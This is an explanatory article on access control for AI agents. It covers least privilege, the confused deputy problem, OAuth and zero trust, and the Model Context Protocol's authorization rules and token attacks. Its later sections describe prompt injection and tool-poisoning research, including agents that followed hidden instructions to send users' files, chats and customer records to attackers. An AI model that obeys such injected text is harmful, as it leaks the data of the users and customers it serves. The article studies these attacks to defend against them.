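# Access control for AI agents: registries, brokers and the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other

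## Access control before AI agents

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may read, change or run what. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. Access control for agents therefore determines which company data an agent may read, which software it may operate and which other agents it may hand work to. This became pressing when agents gained standard ways to connect to software, data and each other. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to outside software and data. In April 2025 Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) cites a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, as of February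 2026.

Most of the ideas used to control those connections are older than AI agents. They include the principle of least privilege, from 1975; the confused deputy problem, described in 1988 using the example of a compiler; the OAuth 2.0 token standard, from 2012; and zero trust, a network security model that a US government guideline set out in 2020, more than a decade after its main ideas began to circulate. All four were developed for programs whose behaviour a programmer had fixed in advance, and this causes many of the later problems.

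### How an agent acts

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that can decide and act on their own, with limited human supervision, to pursue complex goals.

A language model takes in text and produces text. Only the application around it is connected to systems such as a customer database or a mail server. Along with the task, the application sends the model a list of available tools, which are functions the agent can call, such as a database query or the sending of an email. The list gives each tool's name, description and arguments. To look up a customer's details, the model writes a request in an agreed format, giving the name of the lookup tool and the customer's number. Ordinary software reads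 the request, runs the query and adds the result, as text, to the model's next input. The model then writes another request or a final answer. Engineers call each such round a tool call. The flow diagram appended to Booth and colleagues' paper shows the same loop, in which the agent may fetch tools and resources for the model several times.

The software that executes a model's requests holds the permissions, not the model itself. The natural place for access control is therefore between the written request and its execution, where a check can refuse a call whatever text the model has produced.

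A company's support assistant might have three tools, which read customers' tickets, look up customer records and send email. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, the model requests the ticket and then the customer's record, finds the order in the returned text and writes a reply, which the application sends. Someone has to decide which tickets and records the tools may read and whom they may email.

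### Identity and permission

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that caller may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, distinguishes the two in its glossary. The terms sound alike and people confuse them, which has practical consequences. The customer database can verify that a request comes from the support assistant, but that doesn't establish that the assistant may see a particular customer's record.

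Inside a company, authentication usually runs through an identity provider, the service that holds the organisation's accounts and signs its staff in. The identity provider issues what NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity calls an assertion, a statement about a person's login that other services rely on. The glossary's entry for "subject" lists software and services as possible subjects but adds that in NIST's guidelines a subject is a natural person, which suggests that agents fit these definitions awkwardly.

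The best-known authorization advice in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial is the principle of least privilege: programs and users should have only the permissions their jobs require. This limits what a program can reach if it is faulty or hijacked. Applying the principle to conventional software is tedious but possible, since someone can read a payroll program's code, note which tables it uses and grant access to only those.

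### The confused deputy

Least privilege helps less when a program legitimately needs permissions from two sources and applies the wrong one. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story he called nearly true. It was set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a system directory. Anyone who used it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also set the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file in the same directory, so they gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in that directory too. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output.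 The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing data.

Every check worked as designed. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds each inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write output to any file in the system directory, but some users had a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare eventually added a system call that let a program declare whether it was using its own authority or its user's. But some applications turned out to need more than two authorities, some of which had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

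Hardy concluded that the compiler was a deputy with authority from both its user and the company, and that it confused the two because it had no way to keep them apart. He favoured capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove their holder's right to a particular object. In a capability system, the user gives the compiler a ticket instead of a file name. The ticket both identifies the output file and authorizes writing to it, so a user with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it to give. Hardy thought capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, and warned that designers who added them to traditional mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. Most mainstream systems were not built on capabilities.

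The support assistant is a deputy in the same position. A ticket from one customer can mention another customer's account number, and the assistant can access both accounts in the database.

### OAuth: lending access without lending a password

Hardy's compiler ran on one machine under one operating system. On the web, applications commonly needed a user's data from another company's service, and for years the user usually gave the application her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text. It got too much access, and the user could not limit how long the access lasted or which data it covered. She could not revoke one application's access without revoking access for all of them, and a breach at any one exposed her password and all the data it protected.

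OAuth replaces the password with a separate credential and divides the transaction among four roles. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print her photos from a photo-sharing site. She is the user, which the standard calls the resource owner. The printing service is the client, the application that wants access. The photo site is the resource server, which holds the data. The authorization server, which the photo site trusts, issues credentials. In the most common version, the printing service sends her to the authorization server, where she logs in and approves the request without revealing her password to the printing service. The authorization server then sends her back to the printing service with a code. The printing service exchanges the code for an access token and presents the token to the photo site, which checks it and releases the photos.

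An access token is a string of characters that represents a particular grant. It has a lifetime and a scope, which is one or more named permissions such as *photos:read*. The companion to Hardt's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* on presenting tokens (Jones and Hardt, 2012) leaves the choice of scopes to each authorization server, and there is no central registry of them. If a service offers only a broad scope, its clients cannot obtain a narrow one. When a request exceeds the token's scope, the resource server refuses it and may name the scope required.

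Jones and Hardt describe bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use, because the resource server doesn't require proof that the presenter is the client to which the token was first given. A thief who finds a token in a log file can therefore use it just as the client can. Jones and Hardt require encrypted connections and limited token lifetimes, and recommend lifetimes of an hour or less. A short lifetime does not by itself end a client's access, because Hardt's standard also provides refresh tokens, with which a client can get new access tokens. Jones and Hardt also describe token redirect, in which an attacker takes a token meant for one resource server and presents it to a different one that wrongly accepts it. Their remedy is to write the token's intended recipient, called its audience, into the token.

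*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, January 2025) tightened this advice after a decade in which attackers kept exploiting known weaknesses. If a token carries an audience restriction, every resource server must check on every request that the token was meant for it, and refuse the request if it wasn't. The paper also recommends tying a token to its sender, who must prove knowledge of a secret to use it, so that a stolen copy alone is useless. It notes that OAuth originally assumed fixed relationships, in which a client knew its servers' addresses at deployment, while many later clients form relationships with servers after deployment. Agents that pick up new tools at run time also form relationships this way.

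For the support assistant, the client is the agent's application, and the resource servers are the ticket system, the customer database and the mail service. The user's role depends on how the assistant is run. If an employee starts it and approves its access, it acts with some of her permissions, which is called delegation. If it runs overnight with nobody present, it can use OAuth's client credentials grant, in which the application obtains a token on its own behalf without a person's approval.

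OAuth does not solve Hardy's problem either. A token with the scope *customers:read* authorizes the reading of customer records, but the request separately names which record to read. Hardy wanted to combine those two steps. Lodderstedt and colleagues advise restricting tokens to particular resources and actions, which reduces the problem where a service supports it.

### Zero trust

Tokens protect individual services, but companies traditionally protected their networks as a whole at the edge. A firewall kept outsiders out, and anyone who had logged in from inside could reach a broad collection of systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST guideline, explains why this stopped working. Remote staff, cloud services and personal devices had left companies without a single edge to protect, and an attacker who got past the defences once could move freely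 from system to system.

John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester, though the idea is older. Under zero trust, a request's origin is not a reason to trust it. Designers assume that an attacker is already on the network, and treat the company's own premises as no safer than anyone else's. Permission to use one resource does not grant permission to use another, and access decisions can depend on the state of the caller's device, the time of day and whether the caller is behaving unusually.

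Two components control access. The policy decision point applies the company's rules to the information it has about the caller and the circumstances, then grants or denies access. The policy enforcement point sits between the caller and the resource, and opens, monitors and closes the connection according to that decision. Rose and colleagues compare the two components together to an airport security checkpoint. Everyone who passes the checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area because of that one check, so they call the boarding area an implicit trust zone. A checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so they want these zones to be as small as possible, with checkpoints close to the resources.

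The guideline is somewhat loose about how often to check access. Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of least-privilege decisions per request, yet one of their tenets grants access per session and allows that the evaluation may have taken place only "sometime recently". The gap between checking each request and checking each session may hardly matter for a person at a keyboard, but an agent can make dozens of tool calls in one session, and the model chooses each call separately.

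### What agents change

All of these models are hard to apply to the support assistant, and the difficulty appears early with least privilege. A payroll program's code determines what access it needs, but the assistant's needs depend on the next ticket, and the language model works out the steps at run time. One ticket may require a delivery date and another two years of orders. Nobody can list the calls beforehand, so whoever installs the assistant is tempted to grant enough access for any ticket that might arrive.

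| Tool | What one ticket requires | What the assistant would typically get |
|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | The ticket it is answering | Every ticket, open or closed |
| Look up customers | The record of the customer who wrote the ticket, and only the fields that bear on the complaint | Every field of every customer's record, perhaps with permission to edit |
| Send email | One reply, to the address on the ticket | Any message to any address, from the company's support account |
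| Duration of access | Until the ticket closes | Indefinite, through automatic renewal |

Installations vary, and the right-hand column shows a plausible default, not a measurement. Carelessness explains only part of the gap. Scopes usually name kinds of data and kinds of action, and a service defines them long before any ticket comes in. A scope for "the customer who wrote the ticket now open" would have to exist for only a few minutes. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also asked what happens when an agent combines data from several sources, since the combined answer may be more sensitive than any of its parts, and it is then unclear whether the user has the right to see it.

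Another difficulty is that language models don't keep instructions separate from data, as conventional software does. If an employee's surname changes what a payroll program does, programmers treat that as a bug and know how to fix it. A language model receives the company's instructions, the customer's ticket and the results of earlier tool calls as one stream of text. Developers train models to give the company's instructions priority, but training only makes this more likely and doesn't guarantee it. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in data that an agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. An attacker can type the text to the agent directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave it in a document, web page or ticket that the agent may read.

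Suppose a ticket about a late delivery also contains, several lines down, instructions for the assistant to look up a different customer and send her record to an address given in the ticket. If the model follows them, it writes two tool calls. The assistant's application authenticates correctly. Its database token is genuine, has not expired, names the right audience and carries a scope that covers customer records. The mail service receives a message from an approved client. With the permissions in the right-hand column of the table, no server has a reason to refuse either call, whereas both would fail with those in the middle column.

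This is the same problem as Hardy's compiler, a program that uses one party's permissions to serve another who lacks them, but many more people can exploit it. Hardy's user needed a file name and a place to enter it, while someone attacking the assistant needs only to write a ticket, which the company invites everyone to do. Zero trust does not automatically catch an attacker who never sends a request to the database, because the enforcement point can judge only the assistant's request. Rose and colleagues in any case meant their tenets for work within an organisation or with its partners, since a company cannot impose its internal policies on the general public.

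The harm in the example also depends on combining two actions. Reading records is harmless enough if the assistant cannot send anything out, and sending email is harmless enough if it has read nothing private. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder called the missing property confinement, which means giving a borrowed program access to data while making sure that it cannot release the information. A scope attached to one tool cannot express confinement, because it contains no record of what the agent has read through other tools.

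## November 2024 to June 2025: the Model Context Protocol gets access tokens

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an AI application to read a company's files, tickets and databases had to write a separate connector for each, and the developer of the next application had to write the same connectors again. Connecting ten applications to twenty services could require 200 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each service needs only one piece of software, or thirty in total. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the launch announcement of 25 November 2024, proposed MCP as that standard. Anthropic also released support for local servers in the Claude Desktop application and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, Postgres and a few other systems. It said toolkits for running servers remotely would follow soon.

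A remote server has to identify its callers, but MCP's launch version had no standard way to do this. The protocol's developers added one in March 2025 and redesigned it in June.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) names three parties to a connection. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop. Clients are connectors inside the host, and each handles the link to one server. A server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates. The support assistant's application would be a host with three clients, linked to a ticket server, a customer-database server and a mail server.

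Such servers often hold no data of their own. The customer-database server, for example, translates between MCP and the database behind it, so it needs its own login to that database. MCP's authorization rules cover the connection between client and server, and mostly leave this second login to the developer.

A host can start a server as a program on the same computer and exchange messages with it over standard input and output (stdio), the text channels that an operating system gives every program. Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, noted on the day of the launch that Anthropic's first working version used this method. A server can also run on another machine, in which case the client reaches it over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The original HTTP design kept one connection open indefinitely. MCP's creators, Justin Spahr-Summers and David Soria Parra, acknowledged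 to the podcast Latent Space that this was demanding for anyone who runs servers at scale, and the March 2025 revision replaced it with a more flexible design.

Over either connection, the messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a general format in which one program asks another to run a named function. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), each request carries an ID and a method name, and the response repeats the ID so that the client can match the two. Tools need only two methods. With *tools/list*, a client asks what the server offers:

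```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}
```

The customer-database server might answer:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {"tools": [
  {"name": "lookup_customer",
   "description": "Returns the record of one customer",
   "inputSchema": {
     "type": "object",
     "properties": {"customer_id": {"type": "string"}},
     "required": ["customer_id"]}}
]}}
```

The language model has little besides these names and descriptions to go on when it chooses a tool. (Attackers soon began to hide instructions in the descriptions.) When the model asks for a customer's record, the client sends a *tools/call* message:

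```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "lookup_customer",
            "arguments": {"customer_id": "4471"}}}
```

The server runs the query and returns the record as text, under ID 2. The call specifies a tool and a customer but has no field for the person the assistant is acting for, so a server that needs to identify that person must do so another way.

### What the launch version left to developers

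Authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification", according to the Model Context Protocol's launch documents, but its developers were considering how to add them. In the meantime, clients and servers could agree on their own arrangements.

The launch *Specification* requires a host to obtain the user's explicit consent before running any tool or exposing their data to a server. But it also states that the Model Context Protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so it only recommends that developers build consent screens and access controls into their applications. The protocol cannot enforce consent because it defines the form of messages, and a *tools/call* message looks the same whether or not the host first asked the user.

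When a Hacker News reader asked why MCP worked only locally, Anthropic's Spahr-Summers replied that remote connections raised many more questions, including deployment, authentication and security, and that the team would work through them in the coming weeks. Another commenter thought local operation solved a lot of problems, since data and credentials were already on the user's computer and OAuth was "horribly complex to set up". MCP's creators also said in the Latent Space interview that a core principle of the design was to give the client application, and through it the user, full control of everything that happens over MCP. On that view the host is the right place for consent, and the June 2025 architecture page of the Model Context Protocol (2025) still makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and handling the user's authorization decisions.

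The argument partly holds for local servers. The user starts the server under her own account, and over stdio only the host that started it can send it messages. The server may still need a password or key for the service it connects to, which it reads from the machine's settings. All of this assumes that the server's code is not malicious. *Security Best Practices*, the Model Context Protocol project's guidance for developers, now warns that an attacker can plant malicious code in a local server or in the command that starts it, which then runs with the client's privileges. A host that offers one-click installation must show the user the exact command and wait for her approval.

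None of this reasoning applies to a server on the internet, which anyone can send messages to. Someone who set one up in the winter of 2024 had to either invent a login scheme, which clients written by other people would not support, or leave the server open.

### March 2025: every tool server gets a second job

The revision of 26 March 2025 added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that merges OAuth 2.0 with the security advice of the following decade (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). The revision also introduced annotations that let a server label a tool as read-only or destructive. A host might use these labels to decide when to ask the user for approval, but the server's developer writes them, and a malicious developer can mislabel a tool.

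Authorization remained optional. Under the March rules, set out in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page, HTTP implementations that supported authorization should follow the OAuth procedure, while stdio servers should keep reading credentials from their environment. The page suggested the authorization code grant, in which a user logs in through a browser, for agents acting on behalf of a person, and client credentials for programs acting on their own, such as an agent checking a shop's inventory.

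In the page's worked example, the MCP server itself refused the first request, presented the login page, issued the code, exchanged it for a token and then accepted that token. In the terms of Hardt's photo-printing example, the photo site and the authorization server had become one program. Developers objected that this was too much to ask of somebody who only wanted to offer a tool. In *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec* on den.dev, a contributor to the redesign complained that developers had to implement OAuth from scratch, although most of them were not security experts and didn't need to be.

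In practice, the March rules made whoever ran a tool server run an authorization server too, although a note above the example permitted a separate one. In *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, published on 3 April, Parecki (2025) traced the problem to discovery, the step in which a client that knows only a tool server's address finds out where to log in. Parecki works on identity standards at the login company Okta and edits OAuth specifications. Under the March rules, the client had to drop everything after the domain name and look for the authorization server's description at a fixed path on the same domain. If it found nothing there, it had to try default login and token addresses on that domain.

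Parecki thought the complaint came partly from confusion, since OAuth had let people separate the two roles for more than a decade. He kept the requirement that each MCP server have an authorization server to issue tokens for it. The authorization server could be a commercial product, or could pass the login on to an existing system. PayPal, for example, had just launched an MCP server whose authorization endpoint sent the user's browser straight to PayPal's ordinary login page. He was less happy with proposals to have MCP servers accept tokens directly from a company's identity provider, because these mixed up the roles in another way. He argued that a token should work only at the MCP server, and not at the ordinary API of the service behind it.

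To fix discovery, he proposed using Protected Resource Metadata, a standard then awaiting publication. It has a server publish a short document that names the authorization servers it relies on. Work on the standard started in 2016, but the OAuth working group adopted it only in 2023, after Parecki explained why it was needed. It became RFC 9728 on 23 April 2025.

### June 2025: the server only checks tokens

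People from Microsoft, Okta, Anthropic and several smaller companies worked on the new text, according to den.dev's *The New MCP Authorization Specification*. It became part of the version dated 18 June 2025. The main change, which Parecki (2025) listed first in a summary posted that day, is that a separate authorization server now issues tokens and logs users in, instead of the MCP server. The authorization server can be a product the company already pays for, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID.

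Suppose an employee uses the support assistant for the first time, and the assistant has never contacted the company's ticket server. Under the June 2025 Model Context Protocol rules, the assistant connects to the server as follows.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The ticket server answers with HTTP status 401, "Unauthorized", and puts the address of its metadata document in a header of the response.
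2. The client fetches that document, whose format RFC 9728 defines. It contains the ticket server's own address, the address of at least one authorization server and usually a list of scopes. If there are several authorization servers, the client chooses one. Here there is only the company's login server.
3. The client fetches a second document, from the login server, which gives the addresses for logging in and for obtaining tokens. If the login server doesn't know the assistant yet, the client can register itself automatically and receive a client ID, the name under which an authorization server knows an application. (Later versions of MCP changed this step.)
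4. The client invents a long random secret and computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint from which nobody can work back to the secret. This begins a procedure called PKCE, for Proof Key for Code Exchange.
5. The client opens the employee's browser at the login server. The request includes the hash and a *resource* parameter, defined in RFC 8707, which contains the ticket server's address. The employee logs in and approves, and the login server sends her browser back to the client with a one-time code.
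6. The client sends the login server the code, the secret from step 4 and the *resource* parameter again. The login server hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash it received earlier. If they match, it issues an access token for the ticket server.
7. The client repeats its original request with the token in a header. The ticket server checks that the token is valid, has not expired and was meant for the ticket server, and only then carries out the request.

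PKCE protects the code as it passes through the browser, where other software on the computer might intercept it. A thief who has the code but not the secret gets no token in step 6. The *resource* parameter protects the token after the client has handed it over.

The client must send the token with every HTTP request, even within one session, so the server checks each request separately. This partly meets the stricter reading of zero trust. But the employee gives her approval only once, before the model has chosen any of the calls that her token will cover.

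Discovery also created a new risk, because the client now fetches addresses that an unknown server supplies. A malicious server can put an address from a company's internal network in its metadata, and a client running inside that network may then send requests to systems that outsiders can't reach. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. One possible target is the service that cloud providers keep at a fixed internal address to give credentials to the machines they host. The *Security Best Practices* advise clients to refuse private addresses and unencrypted connections, and to apply the same checks to redirects.

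### A stolen token at the customer database

The *resource* parameter is meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, according to *MCP Specs Update All About Auth*, a summary from Auth0, a company that sells login services. More precisely, a malicious server may still receive a token, but that token should not work anywhere else.

Suppose someone at the company adds a parcel-tracking server run by an attacker to the support assistant. The attacker can write anything in the server's metadata document, so he names the company's login server as his authorization server and lists *customers:read* among his scopes. The assistant follows the seven steps. The employee sees her company's usual login page and approves, and the client sends the resulting token to the tracking server, as clients are supposed to do. MCP forbids a client to send a server any token that does not come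 from that server's authorization server, but the rule doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker has listed the company's login server as his authorization server.

The attacker then sends the token to the customer-database server with a *tools/call* message asking for customer 4471. The token is genuine and unexpired, and its scope covers customer records. The attacker's success depends on whether the login server wrote an audience into the token and whether the database server checks it.

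| Login server writes the audience into the token | Database server checks the audience | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes: "tracking server" | No | The attacker gets the record |
| Yes: "tracking server" | Yes | The database server answers 401 and returns no data |
| No | No | The attacker gets the record |
| No | Yes | The database server refuses the attacker, but also refuses the assistant's own legitimate tokens |

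In the second row, the defence works as intended. The client put the tracking server's address in the *resource* parameter, which must identify the server where the client will use the token. If the client had copied an address supplied by the tracking server, it could have ended up requesting a database token for the attacker. The login server can also stop the attack earlier by refusing to issue tokens for a tracking server it does not recognise.

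The last row is awkward because MCP's rules apply to clients and servers, but the login server is often a product written for other purposes before MCP existed. Clients must send the *resource* parameter whether or not the login server supports it. If the login server ignores the parameter, the tokens may specify no audience, or the same one for the whole company. A database server that follows MCP must then reject them all, unless it has another way to verify that a token was meant for it. A developer who finds that nothing works will be tempted to switch the check off, which leads to the problem in the third row. The official text of November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025), says the protection exists only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability", and the Model Context Protocol (2026) text of 28 July 2026 repeats the condition.

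The audience check also doesn't stop a malicious server from misusing data the assistant sends it directly. If the model includes a customer's home address in a request for tracking information, the attacker gets the address without stealing a token.

### Token passthrough

The *Security Best Practices* forbid token passthrough, a shortcut that many developers would otherwise take. The company's ticket server needs a token to call the programming interface of the ticketing service behind it. With token passthrough, the server would forward the token it received from the assistant, which is the easiest solution.

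For passthrough to work, the ticket server must skip the audience check and accept a token that the authorization server issued for a different service. Anyone who has stolen a token for the ticketing service can then use the ticket server to extract data. In another case of the confused deputy problem, the ticketing service may wrongly treat the token as verified by the ticket server, or the request as coming from the ticket server itself.

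If the ticket server can't read the token's format, it can't tell its clients apart. The ticketing service's logs may attribute requests to the wrong program, making it hard for an investigator to reconstruct afterwards who read what. Request limits that depend on knowing the caller also stop working.

MCP therefore requires two tokens. The assistant's token is valid only at the ticket server. When the ticket server calls the ticketing service, it acts as an OAuth client and uses a token from that service's authorization server.

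### The proxy with one client ID

A server that follows the two-token rule can still be vulnerable to the other attack the guidance describes, which doesn't require a stolen token. This attack targets MCP proxy servers, which connect MCP clients to another company's service. The March 2025 specification had described how such a server sends the user to the other company's login, receives that company's token and issues its own token to the client.

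The weakness comes from client registration. MCP clients can often register themselves automatically, since nobody can register every client with every server in advance. Parecki compared this to the email program Thunderbird, whose developers can't sign up with every mail server. He also expected most commercial services to refuse automatic registration on their production systems, because it leaves no record of who built a client. So a proxy typically registers with the service once by hand and uses that one fixed client ID for all MCP clients, even though each has its own ID with the proxy.

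Suppose the ticketing service belongs to an outside company, and another firm runs an MCP proxy for it. The employee connects the support assistant through the proxy. The ticketing service's login page shows a prompt requesting permission for the proxy to read her tickets. She agrees, and the page stores a cookie in her browser so that the prompt doesn't appear again.

An attacker now registers his own client with the proxy, which accepts registrations from anyone, and gives an address he controls for receiving codes. He sends the employee a link that starts a login for his client. When she clicks it, the proxy forwards her browser to the ticketing service under the usual fixed client ID. The ticketing service finds its cookie, treats the client as already approved and doesn't ask her again, so the login continues without any further action from her. The service returns a code to the proxy,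 which completes the login and sends a code of its own to the address registered for the attacker's client. He exchanges that code for a token and reads tickets through the proxy as if he were the employee.

PKCE doesn't stop the attacker, because it proves that whoever redeems a code also started the login, and he did. The token also passes the audience check, since the proxy issued it for use at the proxy. As with Hardy's compiler, every component follows its rules. The employee consented to the proxy for use with the assistant, but the ticketing service recorded her consent for the proxy in general.

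The attack requires four conditions: a fixed client ID at the outside service, automatic registration at the proxy, a cookie that remembers consent, and a proxy that doesn't ask for consent itself. A developer who runs a proxy can rarely change how the outside service behaves, so the guidance focuses on the last condition. The proxy must keep a list of the client IDs each user has approved and check it before forwarding the user anywhere. If the client is new, the proxy must show its own page with the client's name, the requested scopes and the address that will receive the result. A user who follows the attacker's link would then see a request to approve an unfamiliar program, though some people will approve it anyway.

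The proxy uses a random value to match each returning login with the one it sent out, and it must not store that value until the user has consented. Otherwise, an attacker can craft a request that skips the consent page. The project has since deprecated automatic registration, but a later edition of the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* notes that proxies that still support it remain vulnerable to the attack.

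### What a valid token leaves undecided

After the seven steps, the ticket server has confirmed that the company's login server issued the token and that the token was meant for the ticket server, and it has the token's scopes. It still has to decide what the caller may do, and the June 2025 specification gives little guidance on this. It describes authorization "at the transport level", meaning it governs the HTTP request and not the tool call inside it. A server should answer with status 403, "Forbidden", when a token's scopes are insufficient, but the specification has no rule that connects a scope to a tool and, like OAuth, leaves the choice of scopes to developers. A developer therefore has no standard way to specify that this employee may call *lookup_customer* only for the customers whose tickets she handles.

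Clients can't easily ask for less either. The November 2025 Model Context Protocol text says that general-purpose clients usually don't know enough to choose among a server's scopes. If the server doesn't indicate which scopes a request needs, the client should ask for every scope the server lists and let the authorization server and the user narrow them down. The text considers this compatible with least privilege because it assumes that servers will list only a minimal set. If a server lists every scope it has, the employee sees a long list of permissions and one button that approves them all.

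The flow also assumes that she is there to press it. In a later roadmap, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledge that its authorization is designed for a person with a browser at the moment of consent, while the caller is increasingly a program running in a data centre on behalf of someone who isn't present. In practice, they write, existing servers rely on API keys that someone has pasted in and on long-lived refresh tokens. An API key is a fixed password for a program, usually with no audience or expiry date, and OAuth was meant to end reliance on roughly this kind of credential.

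The other gap is in how a server gets its own credentials. The June 2025 version forbids token passthrough and says that a server may act as an OAuth client to the service behind it, but it doesn't specify how the server should obtain its token, whose permissions the token should carry or what to do if the service doesn't use OAuth. In *MCPs Identity Crisis When Security Theatre Meets Enterprise Reality*, the developer peteski22 (2025) complained that MCP bans the easy method without providing a standard alternative, and that as a result even official servers don't follow the recommended practice.

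This could undo much of what the seven steps achieve for the support assistant. The customer-database server may check the employee's token correctly and then query the database with an administrator's password from a configuration file. If the database has its own rules about which employees may read which records, they no longer apply, because the query runs with the administrator's access. The only remaining limits are those the MCP server's developer thought to write. Tigera, a vendor of network security software, makes a similar complaint in *MCP's Auth Hardening* about the 2026 revision, which strengthened the OAuth steps again but still left per-request authorization, delegation and audit to whoever runs the server.

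## 2025: attacks that use an agent's valid permissions

MCP's login rules establish who issued a token and which server it is for, but not why an agent makes a particular call. In spring 2025, while MCP's developers were still reworking the login steps, security researchers showed that an attacker could change what the model reads, without tampering with tokens, and so get the agent to make harmful calls with permissions its user had granted.

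The attacker's text can arrive in a tool's description, in a later change to a description the user has already approved, or in data that a trustworthy tool returns.

### Instructions in a tool's description

Hosts generally copy servers' tool descriptions unchanged into the model's input, so an attacker who writes a description can include instructions for the model. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, named this attack tool poisoning in *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025).

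Invariant Labs connected Cursor, a programming assistant, to an MCP server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read certain files on the user's computer and pass their contents along in an extra field of the call. These files included the settings for the user's other MCP servers, which typically contain credentials, and a private key for logging in to remote machines. Cursor read the files and sent their contents. It asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog showed a simplified tool name and hid the key completely.

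Three weeks later, *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, described a version of the attack that starts only after a trigger. The tool's description tells the model to forward the whole conversation once the user types an ordinary phrase, such as "thank you". The trigger can also be a pattern typical of API keys or financial identifiers, so that the attacker receives mainly conversations likely to contain valuable data.

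The attacker in the previous section's parcel-tracking example could use the same method. The audience check kept him from using a stolen token at the customer database, but he could instead write a description that leads the model to look up a customer's record and include it in the tracking request. The support assistant would present its own token to the database server, and the token's issuer, audience and scope would all pass the server's checks.

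### A definition that changes after approval

Reading a tool's full description before approving a server protects a user only while the description stays the same. Clients request the tool list again in later sessions, and the server can return a different one. Invariant Labs called this a rug pull and compared it to attacks on Python's public package index, where attackers have uploaded packages and added harmful code to them later. Some clients showed the description at installation but didn't notify users of later changes, so the original approval also covered any description the server sent afterward.

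More than a year later, a server that a user already trusted could still often change its capabilities or its access to data without a new approval, according to the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026). There has been at least one real case, involving postmark-mcp, a server for sending email. VentureBeat dates its compromise to version 1.0.16, so people who had installed an earlier version had no reason to suspect the update.

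A client can store a fingerprint of each tool description and refuse any description that no longer matches its fingerprint. Engineers call this pinning, and some registries later adopted it. Pinning detects changes, so it doesn't protect against a description that contained the attacker's text from the start.

### The WhatsApp case

*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 7 April 2025) combines a poisoned description with a rug pull. The researchers connected an agent to two servers. One was trustworthy and let the agent list the user's WhatsApp chats and send messages. The other, which the researchers controlled, offered a random fact of the day. Its description was harmless when the user installed the server. From the second launch on, the server sent a new description with instructions to address outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's chats. Cursor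 followed these instructions in the test.

The fact-of-the-day tool never ran. Its server held no WhatsApp permission and exchanged no messages with the WhatsApp server. The two servers shared only the model's input, which contained the tool descriptions from all connected servers. Invariant Labs had already shown this kind of influence, which it calls shadowing, in its article of 1 April. In that example, a tool for adding numbers caused Cursor to redirect every email that it sent using a trusted email server. Running the malicious server in an isolated environment would not have stopped the attack, because it works through the text of the tool's description.

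As in the earlier test, Cursor asked for approval before sending. The dialog showed a bare phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong, and a message that appeared to be a short greeting. The same message also contained the chats, but the user would have to scroll right to see them.

The agent had valid permission to send any text to any number. Limiting the agent to the recipient the user had just named would have stopped the attack, because its call named someone else. Limiting it to her saved contacts would also have stopped the attack, unless the attacker was one of them. The saved-contacts rule is easier to enforce because it needs only her address book. The stricter rule depends on what she asked for, and an MCP tool call has no field for that, so the WhatsApp server could not enforce it alone.

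On 9 April, Invariant Labs added a variant that needs no malicious server. The attacker sends the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, which the agent reads when it lists her chats. This also worked, and the agent leaked her contacts. The researchers had to adapt the injected text to the data around it, and they found this kind of injection slightly harder in general. One possible reason, they suggest, is that training leads models to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

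### The GitHub case

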